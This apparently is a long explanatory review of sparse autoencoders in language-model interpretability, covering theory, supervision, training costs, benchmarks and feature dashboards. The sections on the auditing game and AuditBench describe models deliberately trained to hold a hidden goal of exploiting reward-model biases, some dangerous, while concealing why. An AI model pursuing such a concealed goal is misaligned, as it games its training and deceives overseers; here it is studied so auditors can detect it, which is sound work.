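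The companion paper, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, has more systematic tests, on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The team first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run of the model, which raised its loss by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these connections into "modes", each a distinct function. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, which other models had to use:

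- Given only the description, a judge model could tell whether a neuron would fire on a passage with 95% accuracy, against random text.
- Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron, where the neuron fires strongly.
- Text written from the description made neurons fire harder than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

These results are good but limited. Random text is an easy comparison because it seldom contains anything like what the neuron detects. The descriptions work best for strong firings, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range, and Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They also judge a neuron mainly by its function in the network and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary, whereas the early complaints about neurons were mostly about the texts.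 *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply on LessWrong, asks which texts the results rest on and calls for repeating the tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. That is a fair request, since researchers look inside models largely to catch behaviour that ordinary text doesn't bring out.

The new work also covers only part of what sparse autoencoders do. Many of them decompose the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The residual stream's individual entries have no special status, so it has no neurons to read.

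Goodfire sells interpretability tools and services, so it gains if outsiders believe that large models are easy to read. It had earlier sold the opposite approach. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* launched an interface built on that method, and the company had retired the interface by February 2026. Tigges also co-authored the paper by Leask and colleagues. These people knew sparse autoencoders well and moved on, so their judgement is worth more than a lifelong critic's, but they now have a new approach to promote.

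### The theory of atomic features

A month before the companion paper, Cornell researchers Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) published the best evidence so far for the other side in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model's representation of any input is a sparse sum of fixed directions, which they call atoms, and derive what must follow.

They require that no combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out, where K is the largest number of atoms active on any input. The strengths are then recoverable, because if two descriptions with at most K active atoms gave the same activation, their difference would involve at most 2K directions and sum to zero, which contradicts the requirement. They prove that the set of atoms is essentially unique if the inputs also combine the atoms freely enough. Any smaller dictionary that still describes every input exactly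 must, on some input, use at least twice as many active directions.

The theorem assumes that atoms exist, and its conclusion is so strong that one could doubt the assumption. So Peng and colleagues prove a second result that researchers can check. A dictionary too small to hold every atom should still find the most common ones, as long as training allows about the right number of active latents. Larger dictionaries should then keep the atoms that smaller ones found and add rarer ones.

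They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 72.6% of the directions for a Google model and 69.4% for an Nvidia one had a match in every larger dictionary, meaning a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees). Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most, the median overlap was 1% and the highest 15%, so similar data alone would not have produced the agreement.

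The theory also offers an explanation for feature splitting. In one small dictionary, a single latent responded to most words beginning with "a". In a medium-sized one, narrower latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" replaced it, and in the largest the general latent returned alongside the narrow ones. When the smaller dictionaries could use more active latents, the general latent no longer vanished at the medium size, which suggests that excessive sparsity had caused the loss. Anthropic had found latents for Alcatraz and other San Francisco landmarks clustered around the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the method's most famous example. Peng and colleagues infer from their theory that these latents were probably mixtures sharing a common component, because the sparsity penalty was too high.

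They also answer the objection based on circles. Atoms whose strengths rise and fall together can trace out a curve even if their directions are unrelated. In the experiments, small sets of latents recovered the curved layouts of dates and colours.

All of these results come from embedding models. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next step, but until someone tests them, the result has not been shown to hold for the models on which the method became popular. Matching also shows only that a direction is stable, not that the model computes with it. The dispute with Goodfire may be less direct than it looks, since neurons inside a text-generating model could be tidy while the finished representation of a text is a sparse sum of atoms.

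### What the fit accounts for

The theory explains well why researchers chose sparse autoencoders, because it gave them a reason to reject each obvious alternative. Individual neurons were the wrong units to study, since superposition spreads features across many neurons. Principal component analysis can't find more directions than there are dimensions. Linear probes need a list of concepts in advance, which is what researchers were trying to find. Models trained to avoid superposition had turned out to be just as hard to interpret. An overcomplete dictionary with a sparsity penalty translated the theory almost directly into a training objective.

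It also partly explains the difference between 2021 and 2023. Yun and colleagues already wrote of a "linear superposition" in 2021, but they extended the idea from earlier work on word vectors, which had split "apple" into parts such as "fruit", "dessert" and "mobile & IT". *Zoom In* had proposed superposition as a hypothesis in 2020. The new contributions in September 2022 were a working demonstration, an account of why a network would use superposition, and a claim that undoing it mattered for safety. Conjecture's report followed three months later.

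The theory explains much less about why the method spread so quickly, since it had been public for a year before the method became popular. Researchers also didn't have to believe the theory in full to use the method. In January 2024 Anthropic was still asking whether features were "just a pragmatically useful abstraction" while it scaled the method up to models with billions of parameters.

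## Finding concepts without labelled examples

If a language model represents far more concepts than anyone has listed, a method that starts from a list will miss most of them. Supporters of sparse autoencoders therefore emphasized that training one requires no labels. The methods of 2017 and 2021 did not need labels either, but in 2023 this advantage appealed to AI safety researchers, who wanted to find things in a model that they could not name in advance.

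### Detection and discovery

A supervised method learns from labelled examples, and an unsupervised method learns from unlabelled data. We can see the difference with Base64, a way of writing any file, such as an image or a document, as a string made from 64 printable characters.

To train a probe for Base64, a researcher labels passages as containing Base64 or not. The probe can't show that the model distinguishes two kinds of Base64, because the labels group both kinds together.

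Bricken and colleagues found such a distinction without looking for it. In their dictionary of 512 latents, a single latent fired on all Base64 text. In the dictionary of 4,096, three latents covered the same strings. One fired more on letters and another more on digits, probably because of how the model's text is split into tokens. Neighbouring digits usually share a token, so a digit token seldom follows another digit token.

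The remaining latent followed no obvious rule. It responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is Base64 for six spaces, and this led the team to decode the strings. Once decoded, the strings that most activated this latent contained stretches of ordinary ASCII text (unaccented letters, digits and punctuation), unlike the top strings for the other two latents.

A model might separate Base64-encoded ASCII text from other Base64, such as encoded images, because the text follows patterns that images don't, and these help predict the next characters. Base64 takes three bytes, or 24 bits, and writes them as four characters of 6 bits each. Every ASCII byte starts with a 0, so the first character in each group of four can only be a capital letter or one of a to f. For example, a space is the byte 00100000, so three spaces become 001000, 000010, 000000 and 100000. These are the numbers 8, 2,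 0 and 32, which Base64 writes as I, C, A and g.

Anthropic had already found a Base64 neuron in earlier models, so a latent for Base64 was less surprising than the separate latent for Base64 strings that encode text. A probe could probably have detected those strings too, but only if someone had thought to decode Base64 examples and label the ones that contained text.

### Goals that nobody can list

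Developers can list many of the dangers they worry about, and probes work well for those. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that probes for harmful requests take so little compute that they can run every time a model is used. It is harder to train a probe for a goal that a model has picked up without its developers' knowledge. Researchers would need activations in which the goal is at work and others in which it isn't, and they can't sort activations that way without knowing the goal.

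Researchers could train a probe on something related that they can label, such as lying, and hope that it also responds to a model's hidden goal. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general limit of supervised tools for reading activations. Researchers can train such tools only where they already know the right answer, and must then rely on them to generalise to other cases. The team also argues that an unprompted finding is better evidence than a prompted one. Asking a tool whether the model takes the user to be Russian, for example, already suggests an answer.

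A dictionary can be useful for discovery without being the complete list of features that Elhage and colleagues hoped for. One unexpected latent can start an investigation, whereas showing that a model has no harmful goal would require a complete list. Several of the objections to unsupervised methods rule out a complete list but are only inconvenient for discovery.

### How supervision creeps back

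Potts thinks it is misleading to advertise sparse autoencoders as unsupervised. Researchers expect a dictionary to contain certain concepts, and if those don't appear, they adjust the settings and train again. Potts calls this an informal kind of supervised learning.

The Base64 example partly supports him. Bricken and colleagues report that a Base64 latent appeared so reliably that they used it to check whether a training run had worked, so Base64 effectively served as a labelled example. But the check only favoured runs with some Base64 latent. It did not train the dictionary to separate encoded text from other data. Even if researchers tune a dictionary until it contains twenty familiar concepts, they have not chosen the few thousand others.

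The choice of training data is a stronger kind of supervision. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, measured its effect on one well-understood task. GPT-2 Small reads a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had worked out that the model tracks the recipient's name, the repeated name and which of the two comes first. Makelov and colleagues used this knowledge to build a supervised dictionary, in which they approximate an activation a as

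a ≈ ā + u(recipient) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

Here ā is the average activation over all the sentences. The vector for "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus ā. Together, these vectors work like a sparse autoencoder's dictionary in which exactly three entries are active on every sentence, always at the same strength.

They then compared this dictionary with sparse autoencoders trained on either sentences from the task or general web text. In one test they replaced the model's activations with each dictionary's reconstructions and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right name. In another they edited one attribute, such as the recipient, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. Both kinds of autoencoder contained interpretable latents for the task. Those trained on task sentences did better, and some newer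 designs allowed edits about as effective as the supervised dictionary's.

So a researcher who already knows where to look gets a better dictionary, which is awkward for a method meant to show researchers where to look. But the supervised dictionary depends even more on prior knowledge. Makelov and colleagues call the choice of attributes crucial, and they could choose well only because others had already analysed this behaviour in detail.

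Potts also objects that a dictionary has a fixed size, while the number of possible concepts is probably infinite. If a concept is missing, the model may not represent it or the dictionary may have missed it, and the only way to find out with this method is to change something and train again. He adds that, by many measures, training thousands of small supervised models takes fewer resources than training one large sparse autoencoder.

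The first point seems right, and it rules out using a dictionary to prove that something is absent. It matters less for discovery. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a small dictionary may summarise the same concepts with broader latents, as the single Base64 latent did. This is a conjecture, though, and Leask and colleagues later found that smaller dictionaries missed some concepts entirely. Potts's cost argument is weaker, because someone still has to think of the thousands of concepts. Language models can now write the list and the labelled examples, but a model asked for likely concepts probably wouldn't have proposed Base64 text that decodes to ASCII.

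Finally, the latents come without names. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's post announcing a newer tool, acknowledges that sparse autoencoders "don't speak for themselves". Someone had to decode the strings that activated the Base64 latent to work out what they had in common, although language models now write most labels. Unsupervised training postpones labelling rather than removing it, but it can still save a great deal of work because researchers need to label only the latents that turn out to matter for their question.

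### The auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal, then tested whether investigators could find it. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the researchers started with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained it on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score a chatbot's answers during training. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but others were dangerous, such as a preference against telling people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal why. Its hidden goal was to please the reward model, including by catering to its flaws.

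The researchers then gave the model to several teams, only some of which had sparse autoencoders. Nanda, who was not on the project, told 80,000 Hours that most teams eventually found the goal and that a team with a sparse autoencoder won. That team's one member in New York finished before its members on the Pacific coast had started work, so they formed a separate team, which did less well. Nanda counts the game among his favourite successes in interpretability.

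The story is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for the tool because there were only a few teams, and they differed in skill as well as tools. The New York member's head start over colleagues on the same team suggests that the investigator mattered a lot.

Later tests replaced the human teams with AI agents, so an investigation could be repeated many times. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier Anthropic work found that agents succeeded when their sparse autoencoder had been trained on the doctored model's own data, and failed when its data lacked the invented documents. The autoencoder may have helped largely by finding the incriminating text in its training data. Makelov and colleagues had measured the same effect of training data, but with less at stake. If a model had a real hidden goal, nobody would know which documents to include.

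Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on generic data only. It did not reliably help their agents, whatever other tools the agents had. It had latents for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea connecting them, that the model was knowingly exploiting the reward model's biases.

The evidence from other models is mixed. Anthropic researchers rebuilt the hidden-goal model on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Simple methods that only query the model failed to uncover the goal. In a sparse autoencoder for the original Llama model, which had no hidden goal, a latent related to reinforcement learning was active when the altered model exploited the biases. The researchers did not run an auditing game, so they don't know whether the latent would have helped anyone find the goal.

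In 2026 Anthropic also released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them, and tested an agent on it with 13 combinations of tools. The most effective tools only queried the model, using varied prompts written by a second model. Tools that look inside the model helped mainly on the easier targets. Some tools gave accurate evidence when tested alone, but the agent often failed to use them.

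All of this came after sparse autoencoders had become popular. Researchers who adopted them in 2024 because they might reveal hidden goals had a good argument and some striking examples, but no record of the method finding such goals.

### Hypotheses from text

The promise held up better in a field that cares little about how language models work. Social scientists often have a large collection of texts and an outcome for each, such as headlines and how many people clicked on them, and want to know what in the texts predicts the outcome. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, turned sparse autoencoders into a tool for this:

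1. Run each text through an embedding model, and train a sparse autoencoder on the results.
2. Select the latents whose values best predict the outcome.
3. Have a language model read texts that do and don't activate each selected latent, and describe the difference.

Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention being surprised get more clicks". Latents trained on headlines included ones for protests, economic inequality and cats. Latents trained on speeches in the US Congress included ones for complaints about congressional inaction and, less usefully, people named Katie or Kathryn.

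The researchers compared the method with several others, including topic models, counts of short phrases, and asking a language model for hypotheses. On synthetic data, where they knew the right hypotheses, its F1 score was at least 0.06 higher than any other method's. On real data it produced about twice as many statistically significant findings. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful. Language models have improved a great deal since, so the comparison with prompting is worth repeating.

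Economists have taken up the idea too. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines a large set of candidate concepts with statistical tests designed for large sets. Such tests are necessary because testing each of 10,000 latents at the usual 5% level would flag about 500 of them even if none were related to the outcome.

This use avoids most of the difficulties that sparse autoencoders have in interpretability. The claim is about the texts, so it doesn't matter whether a latent matches one of the embedding model's own features. A researcher can take the description "mentions surprise", label which headlines fit it, and test whether those labels predict clicks. If the latent was unreliable or the description wrong, the check fails and the researcher loses little.

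### Known and unknown concepts

In *Position*, which appeared at ICML in 2026, the same five researchers generalize from this experience. They argue that sparse autoencoders may be worse than other methods for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. Acting on a known concept means starting with it, as when someone asks whether a text mentions dogs or tells the model to be less sycophantic, whereas a discovery task produces the concept as its output. By "unknown" they mean only that the researcher couldn't have named the concept that answers the question. Surprise is a familiar concept, for example, but a researcher may not have known that it predicts clicks.

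They use this distinction to reconcile two sets of results. The best-known failures, in which linear probes and plain prompting did better, concerned known concepts. We would expect this in detection, because a probe trained on the activation has access to all the activation's information about a concept. The latents are computed from the activation, so they can't add any.

Both successes involved unknown concepts. One was the work on headlines. In the other, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a method closely related to the sparse autoencoder to study how Claude writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model had active units for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" before it wrote any of the next line, which ended in "rabbit". The model had apparently chosen its rhyme in advance. Researchers would have had no obvious reason to train a probe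 for "rabbit" at the end of a line about a carrot.

The distinction explains much of the disagreement about the method, but it has weaknesses. The authors fitted it to existing results, and one of their two main examples of success was their own work. They accept that some researchers think the most important problems involve known concepts, and they cite recent work in which sparse autoencoders did well on such problems.

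In the auditing experiments, a sparse autoencoder trained on generic data did not help the agents find a hidden goal, which is a clear example of an unknown concept. Sparse autoencoders seem to help researchers discover a concept when it is common in the autoencoder's training data and the researchers have an outcome to sort the latents by, such as clicks on headlines. An auditor usually has no such outcome, and the concept may be rare in any data the auditor would think of using.

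### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic has since pursued the same aim with natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026. Like a sparse autoencoder, this tool compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is English text instead of a list of active latents. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a description z. Another, the reconstructor, turns z back into an activation ĥ. Both start as copies of the model under study and are trained to make ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The reconstructor's only input is the text, so the text has to contain the information needed to rebuild the activation.

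The objective does not require the text to make sense, and without preparation, training was unstable and sometimes ended in gibberish. The team therefore first trains both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which is prompted to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. This reintroduces some supervision here too, and the team acknowledges that it adds unknown biases. The descriptions account for about 30–40% of the variance in the activations after this step and 60–80% by the end of training.

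An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case the prompt mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This led the researchers to look for, and find, faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. It seems unlikely that anyone would have trained a probe to find this problem.

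The team repeated the auditing test with the new tool. Agents that could use it found the hidden goal even without access to the doctored model's training data, which sparse autoencoders had not managed. The comparison is not entirely neutral, because the verbalizer started as a copy of the doctored model and so had learned from the invented documents, although auditors of a real model could make the same kind of copy. The team also chose a layer where earlier work had already located the reward-model concept, and the concept did not appear in the output of a tool trained at a later layer. Finally, the team added a clause to the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, because the old rules had undervalued it.

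The descriptions contain many false details. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records referred to a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The team advises reading the descriptions for themes, and trusting a claim more if it recurs over several tokens. A latent is much simpler than a language model, so it has less capacity to add false details.

Natural language autoencoders also need a lot of compute. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so it is impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Sparse autoencoders need much less compute and can run on far more text. Anthropic's researchers still use them, partly to check the output of natural language autoencoders. In June 2026 Anthropic published work on a new variant, the turn-averaged sparse autoencoder.

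## Low cost of entry and a score to improve

In 2023, anyone could rent one graphics card and find out within a day whether a sparse autoencoder would find concepts that nobody had listed. Low cost is an obvious possible reason the method spread, but it explains some adopters' choices much better than others', because a linear probe is even cheaper and the companies that made sparse autoencoders famous spent heavily on them.

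### One graphics card

Cunningham and colleagues worked mostly outside the large AI companies, on donated computing time and grants. They used two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. For each run, they saved 5 to 50 million activations from one layer as the model processed public text, then trained a sparse autoencoder on them for one to three passes. A run took less than an hour on a single A40 data-centre graphics card. Bricken and colleagues used at least 160 times as many activations.

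The team scored its latents with a procedure from OpenAI. GPT-4 read five passages that strongly activated a latent and described what they had in common. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's value on each token of ten other passages, half strongly activating and half random. The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. In one dictionary, a latent for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one that GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. On average, the latents scored higher than single entries of the activation, random directions and directions found by two older methods. Their lead was large in the early layers but almost gone by the last layer.

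"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" tested whether latents affected the model's output, using a task in which the model must work out who receives a gift. The researchers ran the model on a sentence with a different recipient, copied some latents' values from that run into the original one, and measured how close the output came to the new answer. Getting equally close took fewer edits with latents than with principal components.

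The reconstructions lost a good deal of information, though. Replacing one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with them raised the model's perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing between) from 25 to 40.

Nanda (2023) replicated Anthropic's result in under three weeks, in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. He used an open one-layer model with 2,048 neurons and trained 16,384 latents on 2 billion tokens, which took about 12 hours on one A6000 card. He released the weights of two autoencoders, some training code that he called very rough, and a notebook showing how to load an autoencoder and interpret a latent.

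The core result held up, but about 60% of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and these didn't seem interpretable. Six of the first eight remaining latents did seem interpretable, including one for headlines in title case and one for phrases like "and I". Nanda said he hadn't studied this rigorously, and eight is a small sample. If only half of the remaining latents were interpretable, a sample of eight would still include at least six interpretable ones about 14% of the time.

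The encoder rows of the rare latents nearly all pointed in the same direction, and the same direction appeared when Nanda retrained from a different random start. In February 2024, Anthropic proposed that this was a training fault. In this account, the sparsity penalty had suppressed these latents before they came to represent anything useful, and training had then pushed their weights onto the few neurons that are weakly active on all text, where the weights act as an extra negative offset. Easy replication helped here, because a researcher at a rival company had found the pattern and published it along with his code.

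That same month, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) reported that a run with 50,000 latents took 20 hours and might cost about $10. After adopting advice from Anthropic and others, Bloom trained 25,000 latents in about 3 hours. At the same hourly rate, a set covering all 12 layers would cost about $18. He first credited the speed-up largely to a trick for reviving latents that never fire, then found a bug in his implementation and concluded that training fewer latents accounted for part of the speed-up.

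### The cost at scale

A larger dictionary needs more computation per training step and more training steps. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper first posted in June 2024, reports that for GPT-4 the number of training tokens needed grows roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65. Total training computation then grows roughly as the number of latents to the power 1.65, so doubling the dictionary roughly triples the computation, and a dictionary 100 times larger needs about 2,000 times as much. The paper's largest autoencoder had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens.

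*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 sparse autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. They cover every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The Google DeepMind team used over 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes (some 22,500 terabytes) of activations.

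Training a single autoencoder took a manageable amount of compute. With a dictionary of 131,000 latents, the team processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's own chips, so 8 billion activations would take about a day. The total compute was large because the team wanted autoencoders for every layer, at several sizes and sparsities.

Potts, the Stanford critic, estimates that the training compute cost $210,000 to $350,000. He starts from 20% of GPT-3's compute and assumes a modern chip running at half its peak speed, which gives 175,000 chip-hours at $1.20 to $2.00 each. The estimate excludes the cost of running Gemma to produce the activations and of storing them. It also assumes a faster, lower-precision number format than he believes the team used, so the true cost is probably higher.

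| Work | Model studied | Training data per autoencoder | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M and 410M | 5–50 million activations | Under 1 hour, one card |
| Nanda | One-layer model | 2 billion tokens | About 12 hours, one card |
| Bloom | GPT-2 Small | 300 million tokens | About 3 hours |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2, three sizes | 4–16 billion tokens | Over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, for the whole set |

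A linear probe takes far less compute to train than any of these. On GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 entries, a probe has 769 numbers to learn. One of Bloom's autoencoders has about 38 million, roughly 49,000 times as many. The two serve different purposes, but a researcher who wanted to detect one known concept with as little compute as possible had no reason to train a sparse autoencoder.

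### Who paid

Lieberum and colleagues said they released their autoencoders because training a full set was too expensive for most people outside industry. Anthropic and OpenAI had trained large autoencoders, but on proprietary models, which made them hard for others to build on. DeepMind published its weights under a permissive licence, with a tutorial and an interactive demonstration. A student could now download in minutes a set of autoencoders that Potts estimates would cost several hundred thousand dollars to train.

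Google kept funding sparse autoencoders after its interpretability team had become less enthusiastic about them. In 2025 the company released Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 family from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses this release.

Shared software also shortened the time it took to get a first run working. Training went wrong easily in 2023. Nanda's first few autoencoders failed because the sparsity penalty was too high and almost every latent died, and Bloom called avoiding both dead latents and constantly active ones "a bit of an art form". Arthur Conmy, one of Bloom's mentors, posted *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, with links to open code. *SAELens* (Bloom and Chanin, 2024) then combined loading, training and viewing autoencoders in one library. The demonstration for another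 library, *dictionary_learning*, trains and evaluates two autoencoders in about 30 minutes.

These tools also included settings chosen by the laboratories. Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, the SAELens tutorial, sets the sparsity penalty to 5 and the learning rate to 0.00005, the values Anthropic had recommended as reasonable defaults in April 2024. Beginners could follow the tutorial without knowing why those values were chosen.

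### Two numbers to improve

Cheap experiments attract more people when researchers agree on how to judge the results. Sparse autoencoders had two standard measures from the start, L0 (the number of active latents) and some measure of how well the reconstruction can replace the original activation. Changing the sparsity coefficient λ improves one and worsens the other, so researchers compare two designs by training each at several settings and plotting one measure against the other. A design counts as better if it has less error at every level of sparsity.

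Anthropic's April 2024 update describes the appeal of choosing a loss, which let the team treat finding a dictionary as "a standard machine learning problem" and use the usual methods for allocating compute. The team was generally glad to adopt any change that consistently cut the loss by at least 1%. Anthropic cautioned that this work ignored the fact that the loss is not "the ultimate objective we care about".

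*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) lists ten modified designs, all from 2024, and reports that most aimed to improve the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy. That is a lot for a field in which Anthropic estimated there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs that April. It suggests that the score drew people in, though the evidence is the pattern of papers, not researchers' accounts of their motives.

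### What each new design fixed

Researchers first tried to fix shrinkage, which turned a true strength of 2 into 1.9 in the earlier two-dimensional example. In gated autoencoders, from Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind, the encoder uses one calculation to determine whether a latent is on and another to estimate its strength. The penalty applies only to the first calculation, so it no longer pushes the strengths down.

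Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, the example returns exactly 2. Under a penalty, researchers choose λ and learn the resulting L0 only after training. TopK lets them choose L0 directly, which makes it much easier to compare designs fairly.

The drawback is that every token gets exactly k latents, whether it is a comma or the key word in a legal argument. DeepMind's JumpReLU design lets the number vary by giving each latent its own learned threshold θ:

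f = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here z is the latent's score before the threshold is applied. To ignore scores below 0.5, an ordinary encoder must subtract 0.5 from every score, which turns 2 into 1.5. JumpReLU leaves the 2 unchanged. The penalty is λ times the number of active latents, so shrinking a latent's value lowers the penalty only if the latent switches off. This count has no useful gradient, so training uses an estimate based on scores very close to each threshold, which adds another setting to tune.

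BatchTopK, from Bussmann and colleagues, keeps TopK's direct control over the number of active latents but applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens. If k is 50 and the batch has 4,096 tokens, it keeps the 204,800 largest activations across the batch, so a hard token can use 80 latents and an easy one 20.

These designs repair real defects, but each laboratory also tended to find that its own design performed best. Gao and colleagues reported that TopK performed best overall, with gated autoencoders close behind, and Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU as a slight improvement on the rest.

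### Whether a better score meant better features

A better score did not guarantee better latents, as Anthropic had shown in February 2024, before any of these designs appeared. To correct shrinkage, its researchers tried a penalty that flattens out for strong activations. The penalty improved both numbers, often by a wide margin, but made the latents much harder to interpret. Many were active very often, some on more than 10% of tokens. The team could not fix this and shelved the idea.

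Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an infinitely large dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by storing a separate direction for every possible activation. This dictionary would have the best possible score, but a researcher would learn nothing from it.

The reconstruction score can itself be misleading, depending on the scale. The usual scale sets 0% at deleting the layer's activations and 100% at leaving them intact, and OpenAI's 16-million-latent autoencoder scores 98.2% on it. But deleting the activations damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues also found that GPT-4, with the same autoencoder's reconstruction in place, predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

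Human ratings come closest to testing what researchers wanted from sparse autoencoders. In a DeepMind comparison reported by Lieberum and colleagues, people rated latents from three newer designs (JumpReLU, TopK and gated autoencoders) about equally interpretable, and automated scores agreed. The comparison didn't include the original L1 design, so it can't show that the move away from L1 was wasted. But it suggests that later, slight improvements in the tradeoff between reconstruction and sparsity brought little that a person reading latents would notice.

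A better interpretability score was only weakly associated with usefulness. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders of five designs and compared their automated interpretability scores with how well their latents steered the model. The rank correlation was about 0.30, meaning that the more interpretable of two autoencoders was better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

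Karvonen and colleagues looked for a design with a worse trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction but better results on other measures. They found one in Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries so that the first few thousand latents must give a decent reconstruction without the others. These autoencoders did better on five of eight measures, including how well they kept separate concepts in separate latents, but a researcher who looked only at the trade-off would have rejected them because they did slightly worse on it.

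That result is less reliable than it first looked. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, concluded that two of those five measures should not be used, because at some settings an autoencoder's score gets worse the longer it trains. Chanin also trained four variants of the Matryoshka design from three random starts each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those were reconstruction measures. On several others, a different variant scored best for each random start.

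Chanin co-maintains SAELens, so this criticism comes from someone who wants the method to work. It also helps explain why researchers kept optimising a number they distrusted. Reconstruction error is precise and ranks designs clearly, while the measures closer to what people wanted were often too noisy to show which of two similar designs was better.

### Which adopters low cost explains

Low cost explains adoption best among students and independent researchers. They could get a result on a small model for a few dollars, and after August 2024 they could study a much better model without training anything. The timing also fits, since the free weights and libraries appeared in the same months that forum posts multiplied. Having a score to improve probably attracted a related group, people trained in machine learning who knew how to beat a benchmark but had less experience deciding what a neuron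 means.

Probes needed less compute and were just as easy to learn, so these people must have had another reason to choose sparse autoencoders, such as the hope of finding concepts they couldn't name. Low compute requirements also don't explain why so few people followed Yun and colleagues in 2021, when two days on one consumer GPU were enough.

Low cost explains the large laboratories' adoption of sparse autoencoders least of all. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had the money for other methods and chose to spend it on very large dictionaries. That decision accounts for much of the low cost to newcomers in 2024. Without it, most of them would have been limited to models about the size of GPT-2 Small.

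## Feature dashboards and the Golden Gate demonstration

A linear probe gives a researcher a score for one concept, while a sparse autoencoder gives thousands of latents to browse. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues put web pages online, known as feature dashboards, for the latents of 90 dictionaries. Anthropic staff explored the latents together at a "Feature Party", according to the paper's acknowledgements. In May 2024, the company let the public talk to a chatbot with one latent turned up. Both the dashboards and the chatbot were persuasive, but they supported narrower conclusions than they seemed to.

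### The parts of a dashboard

Dashboards differ, but most have some of these parts:

| Part | Contents | What a reader infers |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples | Short excerpts on which the latent is most active, with each token shaded by strength | What the latent responds to |
| Weaker examples | Random excerpts from evenly spaced bands between zero and the maximum | Whether it responds to the same thing when it is weakly active |
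| Promoted tokens | The next tokens that the latent makes more likely | What it does to the model's output |
| Ablation marks | Underlines on tokens that the model predicts better or worse with the latent set to zero | Whether it matters on this text |
| Firing rate | The share of tokens on which the latent is active | How narrow the concept is |
| Description and score | A language model's label, and how well the label predicts the latent's activity | What to call it, and whether to trust the name |

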